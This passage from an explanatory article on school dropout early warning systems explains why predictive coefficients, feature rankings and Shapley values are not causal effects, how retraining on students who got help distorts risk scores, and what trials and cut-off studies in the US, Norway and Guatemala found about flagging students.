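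His main reasons were that the analysis grouped students by their forecasts and that nearly every institution showed the same pattern. Grouping by forecast does not solve the problem in the example of 200 students, who all had the same forecast. The shared pattern does not solve it either, because every institution is likely to have motivated students. EAB found a positive association even for mandatory appointments, which is somewhat better evidence, but a student who keeps a mandatory appointment may still be more conscientious than one who skips it. Continued enrolment could also inflate these figures, because a student who leaves in the third week has less time to meet an adviser than one who stays all term.

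The result of an evaluation can depend on the statistical method. *From prediction to impact* (Dawson, Jovanović and colleagues, 2017) evaluated a retention programme that ran from 2012 to 2014, in which a model flagged 1,868 of 11,160 students for early support. Common statistical methods showed a small positive association between the support and retention. Mixed-effects models, which can allow for differences between individual students, showed no effect. The mixed-effects models also explained more than 99% of the variation in the data, but a close fit does not show that a model has separated the effect of the support from the influence of students' reasons for using it.

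### Who starts the contact

An analyst who knows only how students entered a programme can make a first guess at the direction of the bias.

| How contact starts | Who gets more help | Likely error in a naive comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Staff refer students | Those whom staff expect to do badly | Help looks worse than it is |
| Students choose to come | Often the more motivated | Help looks better than it is |
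| Contact builds up while students stay enrolled | Those who have already stayed | Help looks better than it is |

Many programmes mix these routes, and then the guess depends on the comparison group. Suppose an adviser phones 100 flagged students, of whom 40 would drop out if nobody called, and 40 of the 100 agree to a meeting, which has no effect. Twelve of the 40 students who come drop out (30%), as do 28 of the 60 who don't (47%), while the rate among unflagged students is 5%. The dropout rate among students who met the adviser is therefore 25 points higher than among unflagged students, but 17 points lower than among flagged students who didn't come. To avoid both errors, the college would have to compare all 100 students it phoned, including those who did not come, with similar flagged students it did not phone.

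## Coefficients and feature importances read as causes, 2010–2026

A risk score can help an adviser decide which students to contact, but it does not show what help to offer them. To decide that, advisers often look at the model's coefficients or a ranking of its most important predictors, and try to change the factors that rank highest. This works only if those numbers measure effects, and in most predictive models they do not. Reading them as effects can make useful help look harmful or a serious risk look harmless.

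### Explaining and predicting

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, distinguished two uses of the same statistical tools. An explanatory model tests a causal theory, so its terms have to correspond to parts of that theory. A predictive model is meant to forecast new cases well, so it can include any predictor that improves the forecasts, whether or not that predictor is a cause.

The two aims can favour different models even with the same data. Shmueli uses a standard breakdown of a forecast's expected squared error:

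expected squared error = unavoidable variation + bias² + variance of the estimate

Bias comes from using the wrong form of model, and variance from fitting it to a limited sample. Suppose a correct model of test scores has no bias, but its forecasts vary from one sample of students to the next with a standard deviation of three points. A cruder model leaves out a real cause, so its forecasts are off by two points on average, but their standard deviation is only one point. Leaving aside the variation in scores that neither model can predict, the correct model has a mean squared error of 9, all from variance, and the cruder one has 5, with 4 from bias and 1 from variance. The cruder model predicts better, although it is wrong about the causes.

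Shmueli mainly criticised scientists who assumed that a good explanatory model must also predict well. She and a colleague searched 1,072 articles in two leading information systems journals and found 52 empirical papers that made predictive claims, of which only seven modelled or tested prediction properly. Schools with early warning systems face the opposite temptation, which is to assume that a model that predicts well also explains.

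### One regression, several questions

Even a regression designed to estimate an effect usually estimates only that effect. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, named the mistake of reading every coefficient in such a regression the same way. The name refers to the second table in a medical paper, which often lists adjusted results for the treatment and all the other variables in the same format, so readers may take each row as the effect of that variable.

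Another invented school has 1,000 students, half of whom have weak grades. The school tutors 60% of the students with weak grades and 10% of the others, choosing at random within each group. Weak grades raise the chance of poor attendance later in the year by 40 percentage points, and tutoring lowers it by 20. Poor attendance adds 30 points to the risk of dropping out, and weak grades add another 10 directly. Tutoring lowers the risk of dropping out by 4 points directly and by another 6 through better attendance (20% of 30), for a total reduction of 10 points.

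The table shows the coefficients, in percentage points, that an analyst would get from four regressions on this school's records.

| Predictors in the model | Weak grades | Tutoring | Poor later attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | | +2.1 | |
| Weak grades | +17 | | |
| Weak grades and tutoring | +22 | −10 | |
| Weak grades, tutoring and later attendance | +10 | −4 | +30 |

The naive comparison gives +2.1, which makes tutoring look slightly harmful. Adding grades gives the correct effect, −10, because nothing else systematically affects who gets a tutor. Adding later attendance changes the coefficient to −4. As in the school with autumn and spring tutoring, controlling for attendance removes the part of the benefit that comes from improving attendance, here six points. This last model predicts dropout best, but an analyst who chose it for that reason would understate the benefit of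 tutoring by more than half.

The three coefficients on weak grades are all correct, but they measure different things. Students with weak grades have a dropout rate 17 percentage points higher than other students, even though the school gives them more tutoring. Among students with the same tutoring status, the difference is 22 points, and among those who also have the same attendance, it is 10 points.

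Now suppose that trouble at home lowers grades and separately makes students more likely to drop out, while staff still choose students for tutoring by their grades alone. The regression on grades and tutoring still gives −10 for tutoring. But the coefficient on weak grades now includes some of the harm from trouble at home, which better grades would not undo.

Westreich and Greenland make the same point about a regression that estimates how HIV infection affects stroke risk, adjusting for smoking and age. If an unrecorded factor influences both smoking and strokes, the coefficient on HIV can still be right even though those on smoking and age are wrong. They propose fitting a separate model for each effect of interest. DAGitty's teaching page *The Table 2 Fallacy* gives the rule of thumb that at most one coefficient in a regression can usually be read as a variable's total effect.

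If trouble at home also affects attendance, the model with all three predictors can make tutoring look better or worse than it is. In the earlier example of two groups of 200 students, adjusting for attendance made useless tutoring look harmful.

*Revisiting the Table 2 fallacy* measures the size of such errors with records of 2,963,888 births in California. Its main regression estimates how pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, affects the risk of a premature birth. The estimate for a previous premature birth rose by 10% when the researchers modelled its total effect, and the risk ratio for alcohol abuse fell by 23% when they adjusted for drug abuse. The estimate for the mother's education hardly changed. Larger errors are likely for tutoring because schools give it to students they expect to drop out, while alcohol abuse is not assigned according to a woman's expected risk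 of giving birth early.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest as outpatients. One system learned the rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana's later account in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble sooner and so reach a doctor faster.

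Suppose that with ordinary care, 20% of patients with asthma and 11% of other patients would die, and that giving the patients with asthma intensive care cuts their risk to 8%. A model that includes asthma but not intensive care will correctly predict a risk of 8% for these patients and give asthma a coefficient of −3 percentage points. Asthma looks protective because the model omits the care that patients with asthma received, whereas tutoring looks harmful when a model omits the risk that led students to be tutored.

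A school could make the same mistake if it gave daily tutoring to everyone who failed algebra. If the tutoring worked well enough, a model without a tutoring variable would rate these students as at low risk of dropping out. A head teacher who used the model to save money might then cancel the tutoring that had kept them in school.

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the pneumonia project. On one set of patients they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.) The researchers nevertheless chose logistic regression. It had the same asthma problem, but they could see the coefficient and change it. They could have corrected the neural networks for asthma too, but had no way to find out what other dangerous patterns the networks contained.

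Caruana and colleagues used a newer kind of model to reanalyze the records of 14,199 of the patients. The model adds up separate curves for each predictor and for some pairs of predictors. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (0.858 against 0.843), and anyone can inspect its curves. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, and they proposed removing such terms or redrawing them by hand.

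Being able to see the curves is an advantage, but repairing them has limits. Removing the asthma term gives these patients no extra risk, and redrawing it requires someone to guess how much extra risk they would have without intensive care. Someone also has to notice that the curve looks wrong. If intensive care had cut the risk only from 20% to 14%, the asthma coefficient would have been +3 points, instead of the +9 points expected without intensive care. Doctors would have had little reason to question it, because the sign would have matched what they expected.

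### Retraining on students who got help

A school can create the asthma problem for itself by acting on a good model. Suppose half the students who fail algebra drop out if nobody helps them. The school fits a model to old records, which puts these students' risk at 50%. It tutors everyone with a risk above 30%, and the dropout rate among students who fail algebra falls to 25%. The next year, the school refits the model to its latest records and gets a risk of 25% for these students. This is below the cutoff, so the tutoring stops and the dropout rate returns to 50%. The next refit puts their risk above the cutoff again, and the tutoring resumes.

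Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, use "naive updating" to mean replacing a risk score with one fitted to data collected after people acted on the original. The original score estimates a student's risk given the student's records. The new score estimates that risk given the same records and whatever staff did in response to the original score. Liley and colleagues compare this to a country that vaccinates widely against flu, sees a low risk of flu in its new data, and concludes it no longer needs the vaccine.

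The swings can die down if the school responds more gradually. Suppose it gives students with higher scores more tutoring, enough to lower their actual risk by 6 points for every 10 points of score. For a student whose underlying risk is 50%, successive models give 50%, 20%, 38%, 27% and 34%, and settle near 31%. That last score is accurate, because a student with a score of 31% gets just enough tutoring to bring the risk down to 31%. But it is 19 points below the student's risk without tutoring. Liley and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that repeated updating can either settle like this or alternate between two values in the long run, depending on how strongly the risk responds to the score.

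Checking a model's accuracy after a school starts using it may not reveal that the model does harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) identifies the conditions under which a model stays accurate while decisions based on it make outcomes worse. For example, a school could give up on the students with the highest dropout-risk scores and reassign their tutors. More of those students would then drop out, so the scores would separate dropouts from other students better than before.

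*Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) concludes that old records cannot provide a full evaluation of a model meant to trigger an intervention if they contain no examples of that intervention.

Liley and colleagues discuss more complex modelling, controlled interventions, and a hold-out group whose scores nobody acts on. The hold-out group would show how students fare without help prompted by the score, but some of its members would have benefited from that help.

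### What "risk without help" means

Before refitting a model, a school has to decide which risk it should predict. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes four possible risks when some people start treatment after the prediction. Suppose 100 students have identical records in September, and ten drop out during the autumn. In January the school picks 45 of the remaining 90 at random for tutoring. Nine of the tutored students drop out, as do 15 of the 45 without a tutor.

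| What the September model predicts | Risk |
|---|---|
| Dropping out, whether or not the student gets tutoring | 34% |
| Dropping out or getting tutoring | 70% |
| Dropping out before getting any tutoring | 25% |
| Dropping out if nobody gets tutoring | 40% |

The first three figures depend on how many students the school tutors and when, so they become inaccurate if the policy changes. Only the 40% is suitable for deciding whether to start tutoring. Using the 34% instead could leave some students without help they need. QRISK3, a calculator for the risk of a heart attack or stroke, has the same weakness. Its developers excluded people already taking statins, which lower the risk, but did not account for statins started later. *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop-in* (2017) found that ignoring later treatment made risk estimates significantly too low for untreated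 people, which led to too little treatment.

The lottery makes the 40% easy to calculate. One third of the students without tutors dropped out after January, so without any tutoring 30 of the 90 would have dropped out. Adding the ten who left in the autumn gives 40 of 100. Leaving the 45 tutored students out of the data would instead give 25 dropouts among 55 students, or 45%, which is too high because it counts all ten early leavers but only half of the students who were still enrolled in January.

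If staff choose which students to tutor, the analyst has to use similar untutored students as substitutes for the tutored ones, through weighting or another method for repeated decisions. This requires the same assumptions about overlap and hidden reasons for staff's choices as estimating the effect of tutoring. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023), which develops a model of risk without statins, likewise notes that some people in the data must have gone untreated.

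Scoring the same student twice can lead to double counting. In the school with the four regressions, students with weak grades have an average risk of 36% without tutoring and 26% with it. Suppose an analyst sets the tutoring coefficient to its full effect of −10 points but leaves the coefficient on poor attendance at +30. By spring, tutoring has made poor attendance 20 points less common, which lowers the average forecast by another 6 points, to 20%, even though the full effect of tutoring already includes the benefit of better attendance.

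Sperrin and colleagues found such inconsistencies with blood-pressure drugs in the records of four million British patients. They solved the problem by continuing to use each patient's blood pressure from before treatment. A school could do the same with attendance from before tutoring. But this assumes attendance would have stayed the same without tutoring, which is doubtful for students whose attendance was already falling.

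### Shapley values

Many early warning systems combine hundreds of decision trees, so they have no coefficients to read. Analysts often explain their predictions with Shapley values, which come from a 1953 method for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Applied to a model, the method divides the difference between one student's prediction and the average prediction among the predictors, and the shares add up exactly to that difference. To calculate a predictor's share, the analyst gives the model the predictors one at a time, measures how much the prediction changes when that predictor is added, and averages the change over every possible order.

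For a tutored student with weak grades and poor attendance in the same school, the regression with all three predictors gives a dropout risk of 41%, compared with an average of 21.5%. In a simple sum like this one, a common version of the Shapley value for each predictor is its coefficient multiplied by the student's distance from the average on that predictor. Since 35% of students get tutoring, tutoring contributes −4 × (1 − 0.35), or −2.6 points. Weak grades contribute +5 points and poor attendance +17.1, and the three together make up the 19.5-point difference from the average.

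In the regression with tutoring as the only predictor, the same student's tutoring has a Shapley value of +1.4. The effect of tutoring in this school is −10 points whichever model the analyst explains. Shapley values divide a prediction fairly among the predictors, but they reflect any confounding in the model.

A predictor with no effect on the outcome can even outrank all the real causes. Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, built an example in which three equally important causes, plus some random variation, determine an outcome. A fourth variable is the sum of the same three causes plus its own random variation, and has no effect on anything. The four together explain 75% of the variation in the outcome. Shapley values attribute 25.5 percentage points of this to the fourth variable and only 16.5 to each cause.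 Removing the fourth variable would not make the model less accurate, because the three causes already contain all its useful information. In a school, the fourth variable might be a teacher's overall rating of students' attendance, homework and test results.

Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, are careful about this distinction. They predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly on ASSISTments, an online learning platform. Their larger data set has about 2.6 million answers from 18,022 students. Problem difficulty had the highest Shapley values, followed by the student's earlier accuracy on the same skill. The ranking hardly changed when they refitted the model to different groups of students. Removing the top five of 13 predictors and refitting lowered the AUC from 0.777 to 0.647, while removing five at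 random lowered it only to 0.750 on average.

These checks show that the model relies on the top predictors. Padi and colleagues write that the predictors "are not shown to cause student performance" and avoid the word "causal" for them. A confounded coefficient can be just as stable, as Barnow's simulation of 2,000 children showed. Padi and colleagues also had to correct an earlier version of their study, in which duplicate records had leaked correct answers into a measure of recent accuracy. After they removed the duplicates, that measure fell from first place to fifth in one data set, and they withdrew a finding about differences between the two data sets, along with any advice on spaced review based on it.

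### Advice for one failing student

Smith (2023), in *Causal Discovery and Counterfactual Recommendations for Personalized Student Learning*, tried to turn student records into advice. The data covered 878 students in a first-year engineering mechanics course, with 39 variables for each, including school marks and earlier university tests. Smith first used the PC algorithm, a causal discovery method that tries to infer from correlations which variables cause which. It starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes a link if the two are unrelated once other variables are held constant. Several causal diagrams can often fit the same correlations, so the direction of some links has to come from other knowledge.

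The first diagram showed the final mechanics mark as a cause of marks that students had received earlier. Smith prohibited arrows leading out of the final mark and ran the algorithm again. In the new diagram, the direct causes of the final mark were an earlier mechanics test, an earlier mathematics test and high school mathematics. In a regression on all three, an increase of one standard deviation on the mathematics test was associated with an increase of 0.199 standard deviations in the final mark, compared with about 0.6 when the other two were left out. Smith called the 0.199 the "true" effect.

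That conclusion depends on the PC algorithm's assumption that no unrecorded factor influences two of the variables. Smith notes in the introduction that motivation, for example, could affect both attendance at extra tutorials and marks, and a file of marks and personal details captures motivation poorly at best. Illness or money trouble could also lower both the test result and the final mark. The algorithm can make mistakes even without hidden factors. When Smith tested it on simulated data with only eight variables, one run missed a real cause, though larger samples gave the right diagram.

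Smith then worked out what one failing student would have needed to pass, using a method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The method calculates how much of the student's final mark the known causes leave unexplained, changes one cause, and predicts the new mark with the unexplained part held fixed. In standard deviations from the average, the student scored 0.06 on the mechanics test, −2.57 on the mathematics test and −0.365 in high school mathematics. The final mark was −1.29, below the pass mark of −0.901. The known causes account for about −0.53 of the final mark, which leaves −0.76 unexplained.

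The student needed another 0.389. Smith suggests raising the mathematics test score from 0.06 to about 0.9, but 0.06 is the student's mechanics score, and the calculation works only with the mechanics coefficient of 0.486. With the mathematics coefficient of 0.199, the mathematics score would have to rise by almost two standard deviations, from −2.57 to about −0.6. A student who followed the advice as written would study the wrong subject for the calculated gain.

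Even with the right label, the calculation assumes that the −0.76 would stay the same. If it reflects a long illness or a lack of study time, it may change along with the test score, or the illness or lack of time may keep the score from rising at all. Smith acknowledges that students who spend more time on mathematics may neglect other work, and that nobody has yet tried such recommendations during a course. All three causes are past results that the student can no longer change, so Smith suggests working on mathematical skills related to mechanics instead, which may well be good advice but doesn't require the diagram.

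Smith uses Pearl's method, but other software offers what machine-learning researchers call counterfactual explanations, which usually give the smallest change in a student's data that would change the model's prediction. These explanations can turn a confounded coefficient into bad advice. If tutoring is the model's only predictor and has a coefficient of +2.1, the recommended change for a tutored student would be to stop the tutoring.

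### When a predictive model does give an effect

Predictive models can sometimes measure effects. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Linking a predictive model to causal effect estimation*, prove that an accurate model can measure the effect of every direct cause of an outcome if its predictors include all the direct causes and nothing that the outcome affects. The analyst changes one predictor, holds the others constant and takes the difference between the two predictions. The analyst doesn't need to know how the causes affect each other, and the model can be a black box. In their experiments, predictive models that met the conditions estimated effects about as accurately as specialised methods.

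The regression with weak grades, tutoring and later attendance meets these conditions, because the invented school has no other direct causes of dropout. Its coefficient of −4 correctly measures the effect of tutoring when attendance stays the same. But a school deciding whether to pay for tutoring would want to know the total effect, which is −10. When one predictor works partly through another, Li and colleagues' method measures only the part of its effect that doesn't pass through the other.

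In a real school, the direct causes of dropping out include pregnancy, a job offer, bullying and a parent's illness, and few schools record them all. The model would have to exclude exit interviews and transfer requests, since they can result from a decision to leave.

An analyst who wants only the effect of tutoring needs less information. The model has to account for why some students got tutoring and leave out consequences of tutoring, such as later attendance, but it can omit causes of dropout that had nothing to do with who got tutoring. It can then estimate the effect of tutoring well even if its other coefficients have no causal meaning.

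Pan, Meng and Suk (2026), in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, used a national survey of American high school students to build a model that estimates how much advanced mathematics courses raise each student's chance of enrolling at a four-year college. They then divided each student's estimated benefit, rather than the predicted outcome, into an average and contributions from the student's characteristics. The benefit appeared largest for the students least likely to enrol.

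This estimate addresses the right question, but hidden confounding could produce the same pattern, as it could with daily homework help. For example, students with poor prospects who choose advanced mathematics may be unusually determined.

### Language models as interpreters

It is uncertain how often analysts mistake predictive coefficients for effects. *Revisiting the Table 2 fallacy* describes reporting several effects from one model as still common, but that does not show how many readers misinterpret the results. Language models can add errors when they turn statistical results into advice. Pan and colleagues cite a 2026 audit of credit-scoring explanations in which language models reversed the sign of some of the contributions they described, even with careful instructions. If a language model made the same error about tutoring, it could describe a correctly estimated benefit as a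 harm.

Pan and colleagues trained a small language model to state the estimated effect of advanced mathematics on each student and explain it in words. They checked every explanation against the calculation behind it. On the survey data, 98.8% of the explanations passed, and none contained invented figures.

They also ran simulations in which they knew the true effects. The language model reproduced these effects well when trained on them, with a correlation above 0.9. When they trained it instead on estimates from a realistic statistical model, its explanations were just as fluent, and almost all the remaining error came from the estimates. The audit compares each explanation with the estimate, so an explanation can pass even if hidden determination accounts for the whole benefit it describes.

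## Trials and cut-offs: what flagging and helping students does, 2017–2026

If a school assigns tutoring places by lottery, the hidden reasons that distort school records don't affect who gets a tutor. Since 2017 researchers have published several large trials of early warning systems, as well as cut-off studies of systems already in use. Most found effects that were small or too uncertain to distinguish from zero. But most tested whether flagging students helps them, rather than whether tutoring does.

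### A system, a flag or a tutor

For a software flag to benefit a student, someone has to read it, choose some help and deliver it, and the help has to work. What a trial can show depends on where in this process the researchers randomize.

Researchers usually randomize whole schools, so that some adopt the early warning system and the rest carry on as before. A district can use the results to judge whether the system is worth adopting, given how staff actually use it. If researchers train every school but send a list of at-risk students to only half of them, they learn what the flags add beyond the training. If they assign tutoring by lottery among flagged students, they learn how tutoring affects students like them.

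A trial of whole schools can easily miss the effect of help that works. Suppose software flags 30% of students, and tutoring lowers a flagged student's risk of failing by 10 percentage points. Schools with the software tutor 60% of these students. Schools without it tutor 50%, because teachers already know who is struggling. The difference in failure rates between the two sets of schools is then:

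0.30 × (0.60 − 0.50) × 10 = 0.3 percentage points

Few trials could detect so small a difference. A district could fairly conclude that the software wasn't worth buying, but not that tutoring does nothing.

### Three trials of whole systems

*Getting students on track for graduation* (Faria, Sorensen and colleagues, 2017) tested EWIMS, a system in which a team of school staff follows seven steps to find and support students at risk. The researchers randomly assigned 37 high schools in three Midwestern states to start it in 2014–15 and 36 to wait a year. The schools had 37,671 first- and second-year students.

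| After one year | EWIMS schools | Control schools |
|---|---|---|
| Missed at least 10% of school time | 10% | 14% |
| Failed at least one course | 21% | 26% |
| Had a low grade average | 17% | 19% |
| Had at least one suspension | 9% | 9% |
| Earned too few credits to graduate on time | 14% | 14% |

Only the differences in absence and course failure were statistically significant. They are surprisingly large given that most schools barely carried out the seven steps, and that EWIMS schools did not offer more interventions than control schools, or different kinds. But EWIMS schools were more likely to have a dedicated team for at-risk students. These teams may have directed the same help to students who needed it more, or followed up on absences. Teachers who knew the school was monitoring course failures may also have become more reluctant to fail students. The trial cannot distinguish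 between these explanations.

Fewer students failed a course, but just as many fell short of credits, which could happen if the students who benefited were failing only one course. Faria and colleagues also warn that the research linking these warning signs to graduation is correlational, so reducing absence may not raise the graduation rate.

*Overview and Evaluation of an Early Warning Indicator and Intervention System* (Davis and Mac Iver, 2022) reports a trial in 41 high schools in a southern state. Twenty of the schools got a half-time "promotion coach", who led a team that monitored ninth-graders and arranged help. The Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US education department, puts the cost at about $44,000 a school each year. Among 7,985 students, the odds of chronic absence were about 19% lower in schools with a coach, but students there were no more likely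 to pass their courses.

Even the result on absence is fragile. Before adjustment, the rates were almost identical, at 16.5% with a coach and 16.6% without. The benefit appeared only when the researchers adjusted for schools' earlier results, students' characteristics and the pairs in which they had randomized the schools. Such adjustment is legitimate in a trial because it corrects for chance differences between the groups, but a result that depends on it deserves less confidence.

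Eighteen coaches examined the data every week, but only seven ran student groups and eight talked with parents as often as the researchers had hoped. Attendance and grades were better in schools where coaches did more. How much the coaches did was not randomly assigned, though, and a school where a coach can get busy teachers to meet every two weeks is probably well run in other ways. The control schools also had access to the state's own early warning data, which would have narrowed the difference between the groups.

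In Norway, *Effects of an early warning system on student absence and completion* (2022) followed 7,677 students in 42 upper secondary schools for two years. Twenty schools adopted a system called IKO, from the Norwegian words for identification, assessment and follow-up. It had no significant effect on completion, grades or absence, either among all students or among the 2,745 who had shown signs of risk before they arrived.

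IKO had no significant effect on absence in the second year after adjustment for initial differences between the groups. Before adjustment, it looked harmful: at-risk students in IKO schools missed an average of 21.8 lessons, against 19.3 in control schools, a statistically significant difference. But students in the IKO schools had already been absent more often in lower secondary school, a chance imbalance that can occur even when 42 schools are randomly assigned.

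The IKO schools became more systematic at identifying students at risk, but improved less at following up with them. Control schools were also changing. The government had spent years urging all schools to do more about dropout, and in 2016 it introduced a rule that students who missed more than 10% of a subject could lose their final grade in it.

Weak results from early warning systems may reflect ineffective help as well as poor follow-up. In *Unpacking Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in a Large-Scale Dropout-Prevention Experiment*, Dee, Gibbs and colleagues tested an established student support programme with 2,528 students in two disadvantaged urban districts. The overall effect on graduation was small and statistically insignificant. Results, the timing of the support and how well staff delivered it all varied between the sites and over time.

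### A list of names in Guatemala

A much larger trial tested the flag separately from the rest of the system. In Guatemala, about a third of children leave school between sixth and seventh grade, the move from primary to secondary school. Haimovich, Vazquez and Adelman (2021), in *Scalable Early Warning Systems for School Dropout Prevention*, randomly divided 4,000 primary schools into four groups of 1,000. In the first group, principals and sixth-grade teachers got half a day's training and a short guide on how to help children stay in school. The second group also got a list of the pupils most likely to drop out, according to a statistical model. The third got the training, the list and monthly reminders, and the fourth got nothing.

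The programme lowered dropout by an average of 1.3 percentage points, for less than $3 a pupil. The reduction was 1.5 points with training alone, 1.1 with the list, and 1.3 with the list and reminders. So the list added no detectable benefit, although the model identified 82% of the children who would drop out. Schools had named fewer than 5% of these children in their official reports.

The list may still have been useful. Each of these estimates has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so by a rough calculation, adding the list to the training could have lowered dropout by as much as a further 0.6 points or raised it by as much as 1.4.

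The list may also have changed which children benefited. Principals had marked boys as at risk about 50% more often than girls, although boys were 13% less likely to drop out. With training alone, dropout fell by 3.2 percentage points among boys and not at all among girls. In schools that got the list, dropout fell by about the same amount for both. Haimovich and colleagues treat this as suggestive evidence that the list corrected a mistaken belief about who needed help.

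About 80% of principals in the programme said they had received the guide, but so did 32% in the control group. The 1.3-point reduction therefore understates the training's effect in schools that got the guide only because of the draw. For those schools, an adjustment that works like the comparison of two clinics with different prescribing habits gives a reduction of 3.1 points, with an interval from about 0.6 to 5.6.

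### How a cut-off estimate works

Many systems already run across a whole state or district, so evaluators can't withhold them from a control group. But if software flags everyone below a certain score, an analyst can use the cut-off design that Thistlethwaite and Campbell introduced in their study of certificates of merit.

Wisconsin has used its Dropout Early Warning System since 2012. Each year the system estimates how likely each student in grades 5 to 8 is to graduate from high school on time, and labels the student low, moderate or high risk. The state advises schools to attend to high-risk students first but does not require it. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, studied the predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders.

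Fewer than 70% of students labeled high-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate-risk and nearly 97% of those labeled low-risk. Someone who compared these rates naively would conclude that the high-risk label cut the graduation rate by at least 13 points.

The system labels a student high risk if their predicted chance of graduating plus a margin of error, nearly always about 0.03, is below 0.785. With a margin of 0.03, a student with a prediction of 0.754 is labeled high risk (0.784), while one with 0.756 is labeled moderate risk (0.786). Two such students are unlikely to differ much otherwise.

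Perdomo and colleagues took students whose totals were within 0.01 of the cut-off and fitted a separate straight line to graduation on each side. Write u for the total, and let F be 1 for students with the high-risk label and 0 for the others:

chance of graduating = a + jump × F + b × (u − 0.785) + c × (u − 0.785) × F

The terms with b and c allow graduation to rise with the score at a different rate on each side of the cut-off. At the cut-off, u − 0.785 is zero, so both terms disappear, and the remaining jump is the estimated effect of the label.

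The method fails if people can move particular students across the cut-off. Suppose a system flags students after ten absences, and a secretary leaves the tenth off the record for families who would object to a warning letter. The students recorded with nine absences then include some who had ten, and they are not a random selection. Manipulation like this tends to leave too many students just on one side of the cut-off and too few on the other, so an analyst can look for it by counting the students at each score. Perdomo and colleagues found no such excess. They also checked that students on the two sides had similar attendance, family income and other characteristics.

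### Wisconsin's uncertain gain

The high-risk label appeared to raise the chance of graduating by 4.8 percentage points. That would be a large benefit, roughly equal to the gap in graduation rates between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles. But the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 11.6, so the data are also compatible with no effect. The estimate for moving from the low to the moderate label was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1.

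The estimate also depends on how close to the line students must be to count.

| Largest distance from the cut-off | Students | Estimated gain in graduation (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 952 | 5.7 | −4 to 15.5 |
| 0.01 | 1,888 | 4.8 | −2 to 11.6 |
| 0.02 | 3,461 | 2.4 | −2.5 to 7.3 |

A wider band includes more students, which makes the estimate more precise, but the two groups are less alike and the result relies more heavily on the assumption that a straight line fits. Perdomo and colleagues write that their conclusions hold at every width, and the estimate is indeed never statistically significant. But it falls by half when the band doubles, which is a reason not to put much weight on the 4.8.

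The study had little chance of detecting a moderate benefit because fewer than 2,000 of its 215,000 students were close enough to the cut-off to be included in the estimate. If the true effect were 4.8 points, a study this precise would find a statistically significant result only about 28% of the time. Halving the width of the confidence interval would take about four times as many students. The result is therefore weak evidence that the label helps, and it does not show that the label does nothing.

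The method has two further limits. The estimate applies only to students near the cut-off, who had a fairly good chance of graduating, so it can't show what the label does for a student whose predicted chance is 30%. It also measures the effect of the label, not of tutoring. Some schools may have responded to the label with counselling or tutoring and others with nothing, and the estimate averages over all of them.

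### Absence in a Florida district

Yusuf Canbolat used the same method in Pasco County, Florida. According to the Strategic Data Project's *Do Early Warning Systems Work?*, the county's early warning system marks students as "at risk" after seven absences and "off track" after 18. Either mark prompts teachers and social workers to contact the family and stress the importance of attendance.

Canbolat found no overall effect at either cut-off. Among better-off students, however, the "off track" mark reduced chronic absence (missing at least a tenth of the school year). CEEP's *Early Warning for Whom?* (2024), a policy brief by Canbolat, gives the reduction as 1.3 percentage points, or 22%. The Strategic Data Project reports a larger one, from 5.9% to 4.0%. Neither mark had a significant effect on students from poorer families.

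Canbolat told Education Week (2024) that the reasons for poorer students' absence are harder to influence because these students are more likely to have jobs or look after younger siblings. This explanation is plausible, since a phone call may be enough for a family that hadn't noticed how many days its child had missed, but it does not provide childcare. Another problem was that the system marked so many students, with 28% at risk and another 16% off track. KQED's *early warning systems fall short in combating absenteeism at school* reports that schools could not begin to meet all these students' needs, so staff concentrated on the most severe cases. This would help explain why the mark at seven absences had no effect.

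The difference between richer and poorer students still needs confirmation. With two lines and two groups of students, there were at least four chances to find an effect. If the marks had no effect and the four tests were independent, at least one test would still be statistically significant about 19% of the time. The data also come from 2020–21 and 2021–22, when the pandemic disrupted attendance.

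### Whether a flag can do harm

A flag could hurt the students it is meant to help, as Hwang suspected the special education label did. A teacher who expects less of a student flagged as "high risk" may ask them easier questions or put less effort into marking their work, and a student who learns of the flag may give up sooner.

A cut-off study measures the combined effect of a flag's benefits and harms. Suppose half of the flagged students near the cut-off get a tutor, who lowers their risk of dropping out by 8 percentage points. The flag also makes teachers more pessimistic about all the flagged students, which raises their risk by 4 points. The average effect is (0.5 × −8) + 4, or zero. The study would find no jump in dropout at the cut-off, because the benefit of tutoring offset the harm from the label.

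In Wisconsin, the intervals make it unlikely that either label lowered graduation by more than two or three percentage points among students near the cut-offs. But the moderate label may also lower expectations, so comparing it with the high-risk label misses any harm they share. Staff can also see each student's predicted chance of graduating. If teachers' expectations fall gradually with that number, students at 0.754 and 0.756 are harmed almost equally, and outcomes show no jump at the cut-off.

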